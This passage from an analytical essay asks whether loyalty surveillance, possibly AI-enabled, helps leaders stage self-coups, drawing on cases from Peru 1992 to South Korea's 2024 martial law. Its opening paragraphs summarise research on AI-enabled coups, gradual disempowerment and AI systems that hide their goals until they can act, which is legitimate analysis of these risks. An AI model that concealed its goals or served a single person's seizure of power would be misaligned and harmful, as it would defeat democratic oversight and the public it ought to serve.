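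A leader would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Davidson told AXRP that having 10% of the machines loyal to one person could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This applies Singh's logic to robots, since the units that stand aside let the seizure of power look complete.

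Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a similar concern that does not require an ambitious leader. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. As AI takes over the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Forethought makes much the same point by comparing such states to oil-rich ones, whose governments often become less accountable when they do not depend on taxpayers.

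*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose power without anyone planning to seize it. Competition pushes decision-makers to use fewer people, and those who resist lose their positions to those who do not. Human rulers could eventually lose control too. The argument is relevant to self-coups because crowds and strikers would lose their leverage along with soldiers and clerks. A general strike threatens a government much less if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

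If this is right, a leader who can use weapons without going through a colonel has no need to predict whether the colonel will obey. Limits on monitoring officials should help if the danger is that a leader can predict who will obey, but even perfect privacy for officers could leave a country exposed to what Forethought describes. Forethought's main proposals are instead that AI systems should follow the law, that militaries should buy them from several providers, and that no single person should be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup.

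The leader would still need to predict what the machines were going to do. Forethought points out that researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson thinks a president might believe a robot army is loyal, stage a coup with it and later lose power to it.

The objection to the replacement view is that people still hold the decisive posts and will hold them until replacement is well advanced. Forethought concedes that "full automation won't happen overnight", and its report's main scenarios depend on AI far more capable than any available in April 2025. Forethought also acknowledges that officials can refuse orders or expose them in the meantime.

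Replacement also needs their cooperation. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, and judges, under pressure, let the plan go ahead. Davidson likewise expects people to object to military robots that answer to the president, because the president could use them to stage a coup. The president would like to know in advance which officials and judges would refuse.

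The argument for foresight may therefore describe the transition to automation better than the period after it. Partial automation would leave fewer people who could stop a self-coup by refusing to take part, so each would matter more and all would be easier to watch. But if armies automate quickly, knowing which officers are loyal could lose most of its value soon after AI makes it easier to find out.

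### Taking power by legal steps

In all the accounts so far, the leader acts at a particular moment and others respond. Scholars of gradual erosion question whether a leader needs such a moment. Bermeo argues that executive coups, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright, have given way to a slower process she calls executive aggrandizement. She counts five executive coups in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) but finds only one democracy, Niger, that had one between 2000 and 2013.

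Her narrow definition partly explains why these numbers are so much lower than Chin and Wright's 46 cases since 1945. Her period also ends before the moves by President Saied in Tunisia and President Yoon in South Korea. Sudden self-coups still happen, but a leader who wants more power now has a well-tried alternative.

Turkey is Bermeo's main example. Erdoğan's party won the 2002 national elections, and parliament passed more than 500 laws in the government's first two years. A 2010 referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, including one that let the president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister direct power to appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the national intelligence agency to collect information from any entity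 in the country without a judge's permission. In the argument for foresight, surveillance comes first and encourages the leader to seize power, but Turkey's government acquired its sweeping surveillance powers as one step in the erosion of democracy.

In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa called for a constitutional assembly in 2007, and 82% of the electorate backed it in a referendum. Correa then convinced the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative work, whereas Fujimori had used tanks to shut down Peru's Congress.

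Each of these changes has formal approval, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate, as Bermeo stresses. An official who objects cannot point to an unlawful order and may be the one breaking the law. Because the changes are gradual, the leader can also see who complies and who resists at each appointment, prosecution and court ruling, and can usually survive a single defeat. This conduct is probably better evidence of loyalty than anything in an officer's private messages, and the leader can gather it without AI.

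The erosion view differs from the claim on timing. A leader who moves in steps has no single night to choose, so surveillance is much less useful for deciding when to act. It could still help the leader decide whom to target, but the leader can learn part of that by watching how people handled the previous step.

Davidson also uses "executive coup" for this slower route, with Venezuela as the best example, and part of Forethought's report is about it. AI could speed it up in ways that have little to do with loyalty. Governments often hold legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law selectively against political opponents on a much larger scale.

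Gradual erosion still depends on compliance, though. The leaders described in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* (Cleary and Öztürk 2022) took control of state bureaucracies, jailed opponents and persecuted opposition parties. They needed prosecutors to bring the cases and police to make the arrests. Evo Morales needed judges to approve his further term in Bolivia. Legal cover makes refusal rarer and easier to punish, but a court that strikes down a law can still undo years of the leader's work.

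Foresight has some value on this route too. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where democracy survived an incumbent's attempt to dismantle it with similar countries where it did not. Where democracy survived, incumbents had made critical errors, including major policy blunders and miscalculations, and eventually lost office as a result. A leader trying to avoid such errors might learn more from studying voters than from monitoring military officers.

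Some leaders who take the slow route face a sudden crisis in the end. President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine interfered with the courts and the police, manoeuvred for a large parliamentary majority and brought back an older constitution that let him hire and fire governors and ministers. He still faced months of mass protest and lost office in February 2014. Years of legal manoeuvring had given him little chance to learn what the police and the army would do for him in Kyiv, and by then his future depended on it.

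## Do self-coups fail because leaders misjudge who will support them?

If sitting leaders mainly lack foresight about who will support them, most failed self-coups should involve leaders who expected support and did not get it. Political scientists have studied what support leaders received far more closely than what support they expected. Their main finding is that self-coups succeed when the armed forces back them and fail otherwise.

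That finding fits the idea that leaders misjudge their armies, but it doesn't show that they do. A president who expects impeachment tomorrow may go ahead knowing that the generals' support is doubtful. An army may go along on the first night and withdraw its support within a week. Better information could have mattered only if the leader wrongly expected backing, the army's unwillingness was already detectable, and the leader would have acted differently on learning of it.

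### Nine attempts in democracies

Pion-Berlin and colleagues picked nine self-coups from the Cline Center's list, all of which began in at least minimally democratic systems. They left out dictatorships because a leader doesn't need to attack a legislature that isn't independent. For each case they recorded the president's aim, the target, who took part, what the military did and how the self-coup ended.

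| Case | President's aim | Military | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan 1958 | Avoid losing the coming elections | Supported | Success |
| Uruguay 1973 | Fight insurgents, stop a corruption inquiry and overcome opposition | Supported | Success |
| Peru 1992 | Make security policy by decree | Supported | Success |
| Guatemala 1993 | Avoid impeachment | Refused | Failure |
| Indonesia 2001 | Avoid impeachment | Refused | Failure |
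| Ecuador 2005 | Dismiss the Supreme Court | Withdrew support | Failure |
| The Gambia 2016 | Overturn a lost election | Refused | Failure |
| El Salvador 2020 | Force a bill through the legislature | Supported | Failure |
| United States 2021 | Overturn a lost election | Refused | Failure |

All three successes are among the four cases with military support. If support were unrelated to success, chance would produce that pattern about one time in 21. But nine cases are very few, and the researchers knew each outcome when they described the military's role. In their summary by regime type, they also count four successes in democracies, one more than in their case list. El Salvador may explain the difference, since they list it as a temporary success that then failed.

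The military column records what soldiers ended up doing, which is not always what they would have done at the start. Ecuador's armed forces withdrew their support only after Congress voted to depose President Gutiérrez. Guatemala's army went along with the self-coup for several days. In the Gambia, West African states intervened militarily, so President Jammeh might have fallen whatever his own soldiers did. Military backing is partly a cause of success and partly a response to how the attempt is going, much as one would expect from Singh's account of coups.

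The military later removed some leaders whose self-coups had succeeded. President Iskander Mirza of Pakistan imposed martial law in 1958, and three weeks later Ayub Khan, the general he had relied on, removed him. Uruguay's armed forces forced out President Juan María Bordaberry in 1976. Both cases count as successes because the legislature stayed shut. Either man could have correctly predicted that the army would help close parliament without foreseeing that it would later remove him.

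The presidents' aims suggest a different reason for failure. In four of the six failures, the president was trying to escape impeachment or reverse an election he had already lost. None of the successful presidents was in quite that position, although Pakistan's feared a future defeat. In the earlier worked example, where success is worth 1 and failure −4, a leader who loses 3 by staying within the law will attempt a self-coup if the chance of success is above 20%. Such leaders would often fail even if they judged their chances correctly. Pion-Berlin and colleagues say that legislative defeats, electoral defeats or obstruction by a high court drove all nine attempts.

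### Which armies go along

Grewal argues that weak, apolitical armies help presidents carry out self-coups more readily than powerful, politicised ones. Grewal's later paper, *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups*, treats a politicised army as an additional veto player, an actor whose consent the president needs. To test the theory, Grewal assembled a cross-national dataset of what militaries did during self-coups.

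The nine cases fit the theory unevenly. Peru's army had governed the country from 1968 to 1980, and it backed Fujimori. The armies of Pakistan and Uruguay were strong enough to take power soon afterwards. The US military is highly professional and did not help Trump. Grewal's argument that neglected armies are the easiest to win over may explain the US case, since the US military was not neglected and Trump had little to offer it. Peru, Pakistan and Uruguay are harder to explain, but perhaps powerful armies support self-coups that they expect to control.

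A leader trying to foresee military support can apply Grewal's theory using public information about an army's political history, its budget and whether its officers have held ministries. The officers' decision also depends on outside factors such as foreign pressure. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal points out that after Saied's self-coup the United States cut military aid to Tunisia only gradually and only by half, too little to change anyone's calculations. He contrasts this with the American pressure that reportedly swayed Brazil's generals. Reading officers' private messages from the month before a self-coup would reveal little about a threat that a foreign government had not yet made.

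### Peru, 1992

Fujimori took office in July 1990 with a small party and few ties to the army. His link to it was Vladimiro Montesinos, a lawyer and former captain whom the army had expelled in the 1970s. Montesinos won Fujimori's trust during the campaign by getting prosecutors to slow down a tax-fraud complaint.

When Peru's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República) convicted Fujimori in 2009 over killings by an army death squad, it had to establish who had controlled the security forces. In its chapter on the national intelligence service (SIN), *El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, the court found it proved that Montesinos dominated both the military and intelligence by the end of 1990. He was formally an adviser, but witnesses agreed that the general in charge of the SIN headed it in name only. High-ranking officers could reach the president only through Montesinos.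 The armed services' intelligence directorates sent their information to the SIN, and their representatives met him every two weeks. General Rodolfo Robles testified that these arrangements created a parallel loyalty, to Montesinos instead of to the army's commander.

Decrees issued in November 1991 wrote part of this system into law. One let the president appoint the service chiefs directly and keep them as long as he wanted. Another put the SIN in charge of all state intelligence, gave it a secret budget, and made it a crime for public or private bodies to withhold information from it. Congress repealed the second decree within weeks, but the government restored it with some changes after the self-coup. Robles told the court that the SIN had worked this way in practice since the start of Fujimori's presidency.

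Fujimori also relied on appointments. According to *La intervención de Alberto Fujimori Fujimori*, another chapter of the judgment by the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República, Montesinos began proposing trusted men for key posts on 10 June 1990, the day of the presidential run-off, and Fujimori systematically accepted them. General Nicolás Hermoza took command of the army on 20 December 1991 and of the joint command on 1 January 1992.

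Rospigliosi (1996), in *El Cuento del Golpe*, a column in the Peruvian magazine *Caretas*, describes the removals that made room for these men. In November 1990 Montesinos fabricated an accusation against General Juan Fernández Dávila, who was due to command the army the next year, and leaked it to the press. Fernández Dávila retired. Once Hermoza commanded the army, he retired three more generals, Jaime Salinas Sedó, Luis Palomino and José Pastor Vives, who would have led it under normal promotion. Rospigliosi calls all four "institutionalists", meaning officers who put the rules of the service first.

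Montesinos and Hermoza did not put the case for the self-coup to the commanders of the five military regions until nine in the morning on 5 April 1992, the day it took place. They said that the Shining Path guerrillas would soon take power unless the government closed Congress and took over the courts. Rospigliosi argues that Montesinos knew this was false, because police had captured the guerrillas' own figures. These listed about 300 organised fighters in Lima, where there were at least 100,000 soldiers and police. But many officers already regarded Congress and the courts as obstacles to the war, so they were receptive to this claim. In the Poder Judicial del Perú's *Cuestiones de Hecho*, the judges found that Fujimori obtained the institutional backing of the armed forces and carried out a coup.

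Of all the cases, this one comes closest to supporting the argument for foresight. The president's intelligence chief collected information on everyone, and the army then obeyed the president. But the documented method was to replace officers. The judges, who were investigating murders, described control over appointments and information, not any attempt to forecast which officers would disobey.

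Someone had to decide which officers to retire, and at least one choice was well aimed, since Salinas Sedó led a failed military coup against Fujimori in November 1992. Identifying him probably did not require wiretaps. US documents published by the National Security Archive (2000) suggest that dissent in the officer corps was fairly open. In October 1990, senior Peruvian officers were already complaining to American intelligence analysts that the intelligence apparatus was "in effect running the state". Retired generals hinted that the army might step in against it.

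The screening also missed some disloyal officers. Robles commanded one of the five regions, attended the briefing on 5 April and kept his post, but by mid-1993 he was publicly accusing Montesinos and Hermoza of running a death squad. Rospigliosi writes that the plotters had planned to move in June and brought the date forward because allegations by Fujimori's wife, Susana Higuchi, threatened to set off a parliamentary inquiry, so the timing did not depend on an assessment of loyalty.

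### Guatemala, 1993

President Jorge Serrano copied Fujimori thirteen months later, dissolving Congress and the Supreme Court on 25 May 1993, but he lasted only a week. Martínez reports in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming* that the initiative was Serrano's and that the army "offered only circumstantial support". The army had little to lose by waiting, since it would share in any success and would decide what happened next if he struggled.

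Surveillance was widespread in Guatemala, but it did not give Serrano a reliable picture of the army. Telephone tapping was an open secret. Two months before his self-coup, Ramiro de León Carpio, the state's human rights solicitor, had found a military intelligence office in the basement of the central post office, with thousands of opened letters in sacks. Some were addressed to Serrano himself. Postal workers said the office had been there almost since 1954. De León Carpio blamed the president's own military staff for it, so the officers whose loyalty was in doubt were apparently reading the mail.

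Serrano's self-coup appeared to have solid support at the top of the military. Martínez (1993) writes in *After the Honeymoon, What Then?* that many people believed three senior officers were behind it: the defence minister, the president's chief of staff and the chief of the defence staff. But a military analyst she quotes said that only a small group of high-ranking officers supported it. Younger officers began organising against it, and an anonymous group called "The Ethical Officers" told the press that 90% of officers were opposed. That figure came from opponents of the self-coup and nobody could check it, but the split seems to have been real. The defence minister eventually announced on television that Serrano had gone.

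Guatemala is therefore the strongest example supporting the view that a leader needs to monitor officers below the high command. It is less clear how much of the dissent existed before 25 May. Officers objected that the self-coup had set back the counterinsurgency campaign and hurt the country's image abroad, but the damage abroad came only after the self-coup. Foreign governments cut aid almost at once, and business leaders feared losing their trade preferences in the United States. According to *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala* in The Christian Science Monitor, the threat of sanctions finally turned the armed forces. The Constitutional Court also ordered the ministers of defence and the interior to help enforce its ruling against Serrano, according to *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy* on the IACL-AIDC Blog.

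Serrano misjudged Washington and the exporters. Martínez says Serrano did not fear foreign condemnation because he had watched it achieve nothing in Peru and Haiti. Monitoring the colonels would not have corrected that error.

A rival account in the Los Angeles Times (1993) holds that the army's high command led the planning of both the self-coup and Serrano's removal a week later. If so, the army was using Serrano more than he was commanding it, and the case has little to do with how well a president predicts who will support him.

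### Tunisia, 2021, and Peru, 2022

Megerisi, in *Saied's Textbook Self-Coup in Tunisia*, calls Saied's closure of parliament "unexpectedly successful" and notes that the military was the president's only institutional backer. Saied had already won the military's goodwill with promotions and a ministry. *Coup in Tunisia: Why the Military Abandoned Democracy* (2022) suggests that the generals also wanted a strong leader who would consolidate the political and material gains of the previous decade. Grewal told White, in an interview for the research group POMED, that many people in the military welcomed Saied's call, as did many other Tunisians.

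The civilians who might have resisted Saied mostly did not. In a separate article also called *Coup in Tunisia*, Grubman (2022) judges that the Islamist party Ennahdha, the main trade union federation, civil society groups and foreign powers were "either unwilling or unable to confront Saied" in the early months. Saied's move also appeared to have broad popular support at first, which Grubman attributes largely to public disappointment with ten years of democracy. Saied could have learned about that disappointment from conversation or an opinion poll. He also learned enough from bargaining with the army, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he relied on secret monitoring of officers.

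Pedro Castillo's attempt in Peru in December 2022 is a good comparison with Fujimori's because the country and the plan were the same. Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress on the day it was due to hold its third vote on removing him. The army and the police promptly rejected the move, Congress removed him, and the authorities arrested him as he apparently tried to reach the Mexican embassy. The Cato Institute contrasts his support with Fujimori's. A poll the month before had found that 66% of Peruvians disapproved of Castillo's performance, whereas Fujimori had an approval rating above 80% and the support of the military leadership at the time of his self-coup.

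Fujimori had spent twenty months choosing commanders. Castillo seems to have acted on a guess, or on no estimate at all, and a few frank conversations with commanders would probably have told him whether they would support him. Knowing this might not have stopped him, since he might have lost office that day anyway. Some observers also reject the premise that the failure was his. World Politics Review's *Coup or Democracy in Action?* presents a reading in which Congress cornered and then overthrew an elected president, and the military and police broke the civilian chain of command by siding with Congress.

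### Brazil, 2022

After he lost the October 2022 election, Bolsonaro met with the heads of Brazil's armed forces and sounded them out about a draft decree of emergency measures. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, who had commanded the army, and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, who had commanded the air force, told the Supreme Court in 2025 that they had refused to go along. Baptista Junior also testified that the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered his forces, which Garnier denied. Bolsonaro never signed the decree.

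On 11 September 2025 a five-judge panel of the court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and leading a criminal organisation, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted Garnier. Bolsonaro argued that he had only discussed options the constitution allowed.

The surveillance alleged in the case targeted Bolsonaro's opponents, whose views he already largely knew, rather than the elites and officers whose support he needed. Federal police accused a group inside Abin, the civilian intelligence agency, of using phone-location software to follow judges, politicians and journalists. The panel convicted Alexandre Ramagem, the agency's former director, of taking part in the coup attempt. Prosecutors also said that army officers had tracked the movements of Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who headed the electoral court.

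Bolsonaro learned by asking his commanders that two of them would not support him, and he never issued the order. So the attempt in Brazil failed without much misjudgment, at least about the army. Asking was also risky, because the two commanders who refused became witnesses against him.

### The United States, 2020–21

Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify the effort to overturn the 2020 election as an attempted self-coup because Trump helped instigate a crowd to stop Congress from certifying the result. Others have described the attack on the Capitol as an insurrection, a mob invasion, a seditious act, a rebellion or a legitimate protest. The dispute is partly about who did the coercing. Their definition covers coercion by civilians, but anyone who thinks a coup requires the state's own forces would reject the label, since those forces did not side with Trump that day.

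The coding of the military's role is questionable for the same reason. The article describes the military as refusing to support the president, but it also states that the closest Trump came to a direct order was one instruction to the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller. Miller testified that Trump told him to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators, including using the National Guard. The military received no order to help Trump, so it had no clear request to refuse.

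Trump had judged officers by their loyalty and had fired, or threatened to fire, those who fell short. In November 2020 he installed loyalists in several top Pentagon posts, which The Nation's *Donald Trump Has Never Understood the Military* describes as an apparent bid to consolidate control. The uniformed chiefs did not follow the new civilians, and they had given Trump plenty of warning that they wouldn't. When he threatened to use the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy troops at home, generals warned him of the political consequences, and Milley's apology and speech were public. Justice Department officials, state election officials and Vice President Pence all refused when Trump pressed them.

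By 6 January 2021, Trump knew that many people had refused to cooperate, in most cases because he had asked them. He went ahead, relying on a crowd instead. If this was a self-coup attempt, a fuller list of people who would refuse could have added little to what he already knew.

### The attempts that no dataset contains

All these cases involve an attempt, which limits them as evidence. A leader who correctly judges an attempt hopeless stays within the law and does not appear in the data. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* does record conspiracies that never became attempts, which make up 281 of its 1,161 events. But police look for plots against a president, and governments have reasons to announce them. If a president asks two generals for support, is refused and drops the idea, nobody learns of it unless the generals talk. Brazil's case might have gone unrecorded in this way.

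Leaders who consider a self-coup but hold back are missing from the data, which distorts any attempt to explain failure by misjudgment. Suppose that 100 presidents consider a self-coup, that half of them have the army's backing, and that backing alone decides the result. Presidents act only when they expect support. If they judge the army correctly nine times in ten, the data will contain 45 successes and 5 failures. If they judge it correctly only six times in ten, there will be 30 successes and 20 failures. Every failure comes from a misjudgment in both cases, so we learn almost nothing about how well leaders in general foresee support from finding that failed leaders wrongly expected it.

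Zhu counts 64 successes among 83 autocoups. Pion-Berlin and colleagues list 25 successes among 33 cases in their breakdown by regime type, although their text gives the total as 31. Both success rates are a little over three in four. Either leaders who act are already fairly good at judging their support, or most of them face so little resistance that judgment hardly matters. Perfect foresight could have prevented at most the remaining quarter of attempts. It could have prevented a larger share in presidential democracies, where only two of seven attempts succeeded, but the presidents in those cases were often desperate.

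In the example, half the presidents don't attempt a self-coup. Among them are 5 who had the army's backing and didn't know it, or 20 if presidents judge the army's loyalty poorly. Better information would embolden these leaders, but no list of past self-coups includes them, so the historical record is weakest on the group that matters most to the argument for foresight.

### How far asking a few generals would go

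Bolsonaro's experience suggests that by consulting his commanders, a president can learn most of what surveillance would tell him. When a handful of commanders can block a self-coup, the president needs their answers, and a refusal is easy to believe because a subordinate has little reason to fake one.

A leader who asks a general whether he would obey learns less from a yes than from a no. Suppose the chances are even that the general would obey. One who would obey always says yes, while one who would refuse admits it 60% of the time and otherwise says yes to stay safe. A no then means the general would certainly refuse, but a yes raises the chance of obedience only to about 71%, short of the 80% that the leader in the earlier example needed before acting. If surveillance adds anything, it is mainly a way to check on the generals who say yes.

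Surveillance might also reveal the loyalties of people the president cannot ask. Guatemala's senior officers could vouch for their own support but not for that of younger officers, and in South Korea, loyal commanders were not enough for Yoon. A president can't ask several hundred majors where they stand without word getting out, but a surveillance service could in principle monitor them secretly.

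Of the six attempts described at length above, only Guatemala's offers much evidence that surveillance of loyalty affects the outcome, and even there the threat of sanctions did much to change officers' minds. Saied judged his army correctly without any known monitoring of it. Castillo could have asked his commanders whether they would support him. Fujimori had a powerful intelligence service, but he still had Montesinos replace commanders before presenting the plan to the rest. A president who relies on such a service also has to trust the people who run it, and Serrano could not.

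## South Korea in 2024: loyalty screening before a failed self-coup

South Korea's self-coup attempt comes closer than any other recent one to directly testing the claim that loyalty surveillance gives a sitting leader an advantage. Prosecutors say that in the year before President Yoon declared martial law, the military's counterintelligence service sorted generals by their politics and used the results to decide promotions. When Yoon gave the order, the commanders in the key posts sent out their troops, but the attempt still collapsed within hours. Its value as evidence about loyalty surveillance depends partly on whether the screening was connected to martial law, which the courts had not settled by early December 2026.

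### The Command and its files

The Defense Counterintelligence Command hunts spies, investigates offences and runs background checks on service members. *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* (Hwang, 2026) traces it to the Defense Security Command, founded in 1977, which General Chun Doo-hwan headed when he seized power in a 1979 coup. Liberal governments later cut the organisation back, most recently in 2018, but Yoon's conservative government restored its powers in 2022 and gave it its present name. Park Sun-won, a legislator from the Democratic Party, then the main opposition and now the governing party, says that under Yoon it also revived 12 of the 47 functions it had given up.

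Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung took over the Command in November 2023. He had gone to the same high school as Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun, who was then head of the Presidential Security Service and later became defence minister.

Investigators looking into martial law found what seemed to be a blacklist, and in May 2025 they raided the Command's Personnel Security Office and its server room. The files described generals' political leanings and rated how close each one was to the Democratic Party, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CIO Investigates Allegations of Counterintelligence Command Compiling Generals' Political Inclinations*. They covered serving generals in the army, navy and air force, and retired ones in line for defence ministry jobs. Several of the Command's officials told investigators that the list dated from after Yeo's arrival. The Command used this material in reports on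 promotions that it sent to the presidential office, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Special Prosecutor Extends Investigation Period for Final Time*. In 2025 investigators were still trying to find out whether Yoon himself had read the reports.

A separate list named more than 30 military lawyers who supposedly had ties to Choi Kang-wook, an opposition politician and former military lawyer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Counterintelligence Command Investigation Headquarters Launches Probe into "Defense Counterintelligence Command Blacklist"*.

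Prosecutors indicted Yeo over the blacklist on 14 August 2026, for abuse of authority. Financial News' *‘DCC Blacklist’ Yeo In-hyung* (2026) sets out what they allege:

- In November 2023 Yeo had his staff give the Presidential Security Service information on 59 people, including where they came from. South Korea's regions vote very differently, so a birthplace is a rough guide to someone's politics. Financial News describes the 59 as attached to the Command's own Personnel Security Office, which would mean that the screeners were themselves under scrutiny.
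- Between March and September 2024 that office drew up a document assessing generals for senior posts. Prosecutors say it took for granted that the heads of the Capital Defense, Special Warfare and Counterintelligence commands would stay where they were, and that Yeo kept generals who opposed martial law from advancing.
- In October 2024 Yeo ordered checks on about 25 military judges, covering their personal details and disciplinary records, to establish their inclinations. Under emergency martial law, South Korea's military courts can try civilians for some crimes, which gives the checks an obvious use but doesn't prove that Yeo had it in mind.

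None of this had led to a verdict when the trial began in September 2026. Yeo also faces charges of preparing for martial law. Prosecutors say he rewrote the plan for the military's joint investigation headquarters so that it could arrest politicians efficiently. 백 (2026), in *'계엄 사전 준비 의혹' 여인형, 첫 재판서 혐의 모두 부인…"이중기소" 주장*, reported for the Korean site Newspim that Yeo denied all the charges at the first hearing on 2 November and argued that prosecutors had indicted him twice for the same thing.

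### Yeo's explanation, and a general who objected

Yeo testified in Yoon's appeal in September 2026. He refused to answer most questions about the personnel document because of his own trial, but said that Shin Won-sik, the defence minister before Kim, had ordered it. Shin had denied this in court. Yeo called Shin's testimony "the exact opposite of the truth".

Yeo's better argument was that nobody filling the high command with supporters of martial law would put forward a known opponent. The document recorded that General Kang Ho-pil had opposed the push for martial law and said he meant to retire, just after a trip to Hawaii in July 2024. Yet Kang was also on the list of candidates for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top post in the armed forces.

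This point is reasonable but not conclusive. An office may have more than one purpose for a document it works on for six months, and a candidate list can include people whom nobody intends to appoint. The chairmanship also mattered less to the plan than its rank suggests, because on the night Yoon gave the martial law command to the army's chief of staff. Prosecutors accuse Kim Myung-soo, the chairman at the time, of helping to set up that command, but The Korea Times (2026) reports that they also accuse him of taking no action as troops moved into the National Assembly. If the planners could accept a passive chairman, they might have accepted a sceptical one, although Kang sounds more than sceptical.

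The dates both help and hurt Yeo's case. *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (Yoon, 2025) reports that prosecutors told journalists in December 2025 that the president had begun preparing by October 2023 at the latest. If so, the whole document falls within the preparations. Judges in a related case found that he had talked of emergency powers in 2023, but they described practical steps only from September 2024 (Financial News, 2026), by which time the Command had nearly finished the document. The later date helps Yeo, but his own defence relies on an entry about a general's objection to martial law in July. Whatever the document was for, the Command was recording at least one senior officer's position on martial law five months before it was declared, which is the kind of information a leader needs under the argument for foresight.

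The objection on file may have been a poor guide to what Kang would do. In August 2026 prosecutors indicted him too, for a key role in the insurrection. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Files Additional Charges Against Yeo Inhyeong Over Military ‘Blacklist’*, prosecutors say that after the declaration he called in his staff, opened a situation room and ordered subordinate units to set up regional martial law commands. A court had earlier turned down a request for his arrest. If the charges hold, Kang went along with the order despite the objection on file.

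A note on Yeo's phone raises the same difficulty. About a month before martial law, he wrote of a "common opinion" among four people, identified only by single Korean letters. Yeo testified on 7 September that the letters stood for himself, Kang, and the commanders of Special Warfare and Capital Defense, and that the opinion they shared was opposition to martial law. Prosecutors say one letter refers to Noh Sang-won, a retired head of military intelligence, rather than Kang, and read the note as an agreement to take part, according to 김 (2026), in *여인형 "메모에 'ㅈ'은 노상원 아닌 강호필…다 계엄 반대*.

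Neither account of where the commanders stood beforehand would have predicted their actions well. Three commanders carried out orders under martial law in December even though, if Yeo is right, they had opposed it in November. If prosecutors are right instead, one of the men who had agreed to take part stopped his troops at a critical moment.

### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon told few people in advance, so he did not have to predict what the ministers he left out would say. Several participants in the cabinet meeting before the declaration, including the prime minister, testified that he announced a decision without asking for their views. The Seoul High Court found that he had violated the rights of nine other cabinet members by calling them too late or not at all, according to KLKN-TV's *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

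President Yoon Suk Yeol then announced martial law on television. *The Soldier and the Democratic State*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, reports that about 1,500 soldiers went to the legislature, including special forces whose superiors had told them that "the situation regarding North Korea is serious". Other troops went to the National Election Commission.

The fullest account of who did what comes from the trial of five commanders, which ended on 21 September 2026. 최 (2026) reported on it for the Korean site iNews24 in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. General Park An-su, the army's chief of staff, issued the decree banning all political activity and asked the national police chief to close the Assembly. The police checked the decree and then shut out everyone, including legislators. Moon Sang-ho's Defense Intelligence Command sent men to the election commission, where they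 planned to seize staff and servers.

Yeo had written a memo listing 14 prominent people to arrest and arrangements for detaining them. His targets included Lee Jae-myung, who then led the opposition and is now president. An earlier indictment also named the Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-sik, according to The Asia Business Daily. Identifying men like these as opponents of martial law did not require secret files.

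The orders became harder to carry out once legislators began to gather. Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command had sent his troops unarmed. Yoon told him to go into the chamber and bring the members out one by one, on soldiers' backs, and the court found that Lee passed on an order to that effect. An officer surnamed Oh, who heard the calls, testified that Yoon also spoke of breaking down the door with gunfire if necessary. According to Oh's account in Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, Yoon said in a fourth call that he could declare martial law two or three more times even if the Assembly voted to end it.

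Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun of the Army Special Warfare Command says Yoon told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, because there were not yet enough of them to pass a resolution. One of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak relayed the order and said they could cut the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. But when commanders at the scene reported "We cannot proceed", Kwak halted the entry. He missed the president's next call, The Korea Times (2024) reports.

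Yoon's side disputes the accounts of these conversations. One of his lawyers told The Korea Times (2024) and other media that Yoon never used words like "arrest them" or "drag them out". Kim, the defence minister, claimed he had told commanders to pull out *yowon* (agents), meaning the troops, not *euiwon* (legislators). Kwak said that was false, according to The Korea Times (2025). Lee has since withdrawn his statement that Yoon ordered arrests.

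Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a security group under Lee, has become the best-known example of refusal that night. He testified at the Constitutional Court that Lee had ordered him to enter the Assembly's main building and pull out the members. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* calls him one of the night's "hidden heroes" because he sensed that the order was wrong and told troops on their way not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly sits.

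By then citizens had filled the streets around the Assembly, and 190 legislators had got past the police cordon and inside, well over the 151 that the constitution requires to end martial law. Soldiers would have had to remove or keep out 40 of them to prevent the vote. The troops withdrew soon after the vote, but a defence ministry inquiry found that the martial law headquarters kept looking for more units to send (Financial News, *Military identifies 180 personnel over martial law involvement, vows strict accountability*, 2026).

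### What the courts have decided

The Seoul Central District Court convicted all five commanders of key roles in an insurrection.

| Commander | Post | Main conduct, as the court found it | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung | Defense Counterintelligence Command | Prepared over a long period and tried to have politicians arrested | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Capital Defense Command | Sent troops to the Assembly and passed on the order to pull members out | 15 years |
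| Moon Sang-ho | Defense Intelligence Command | Planned to seize election officials and servers, and sent troops to do it | 12 years |
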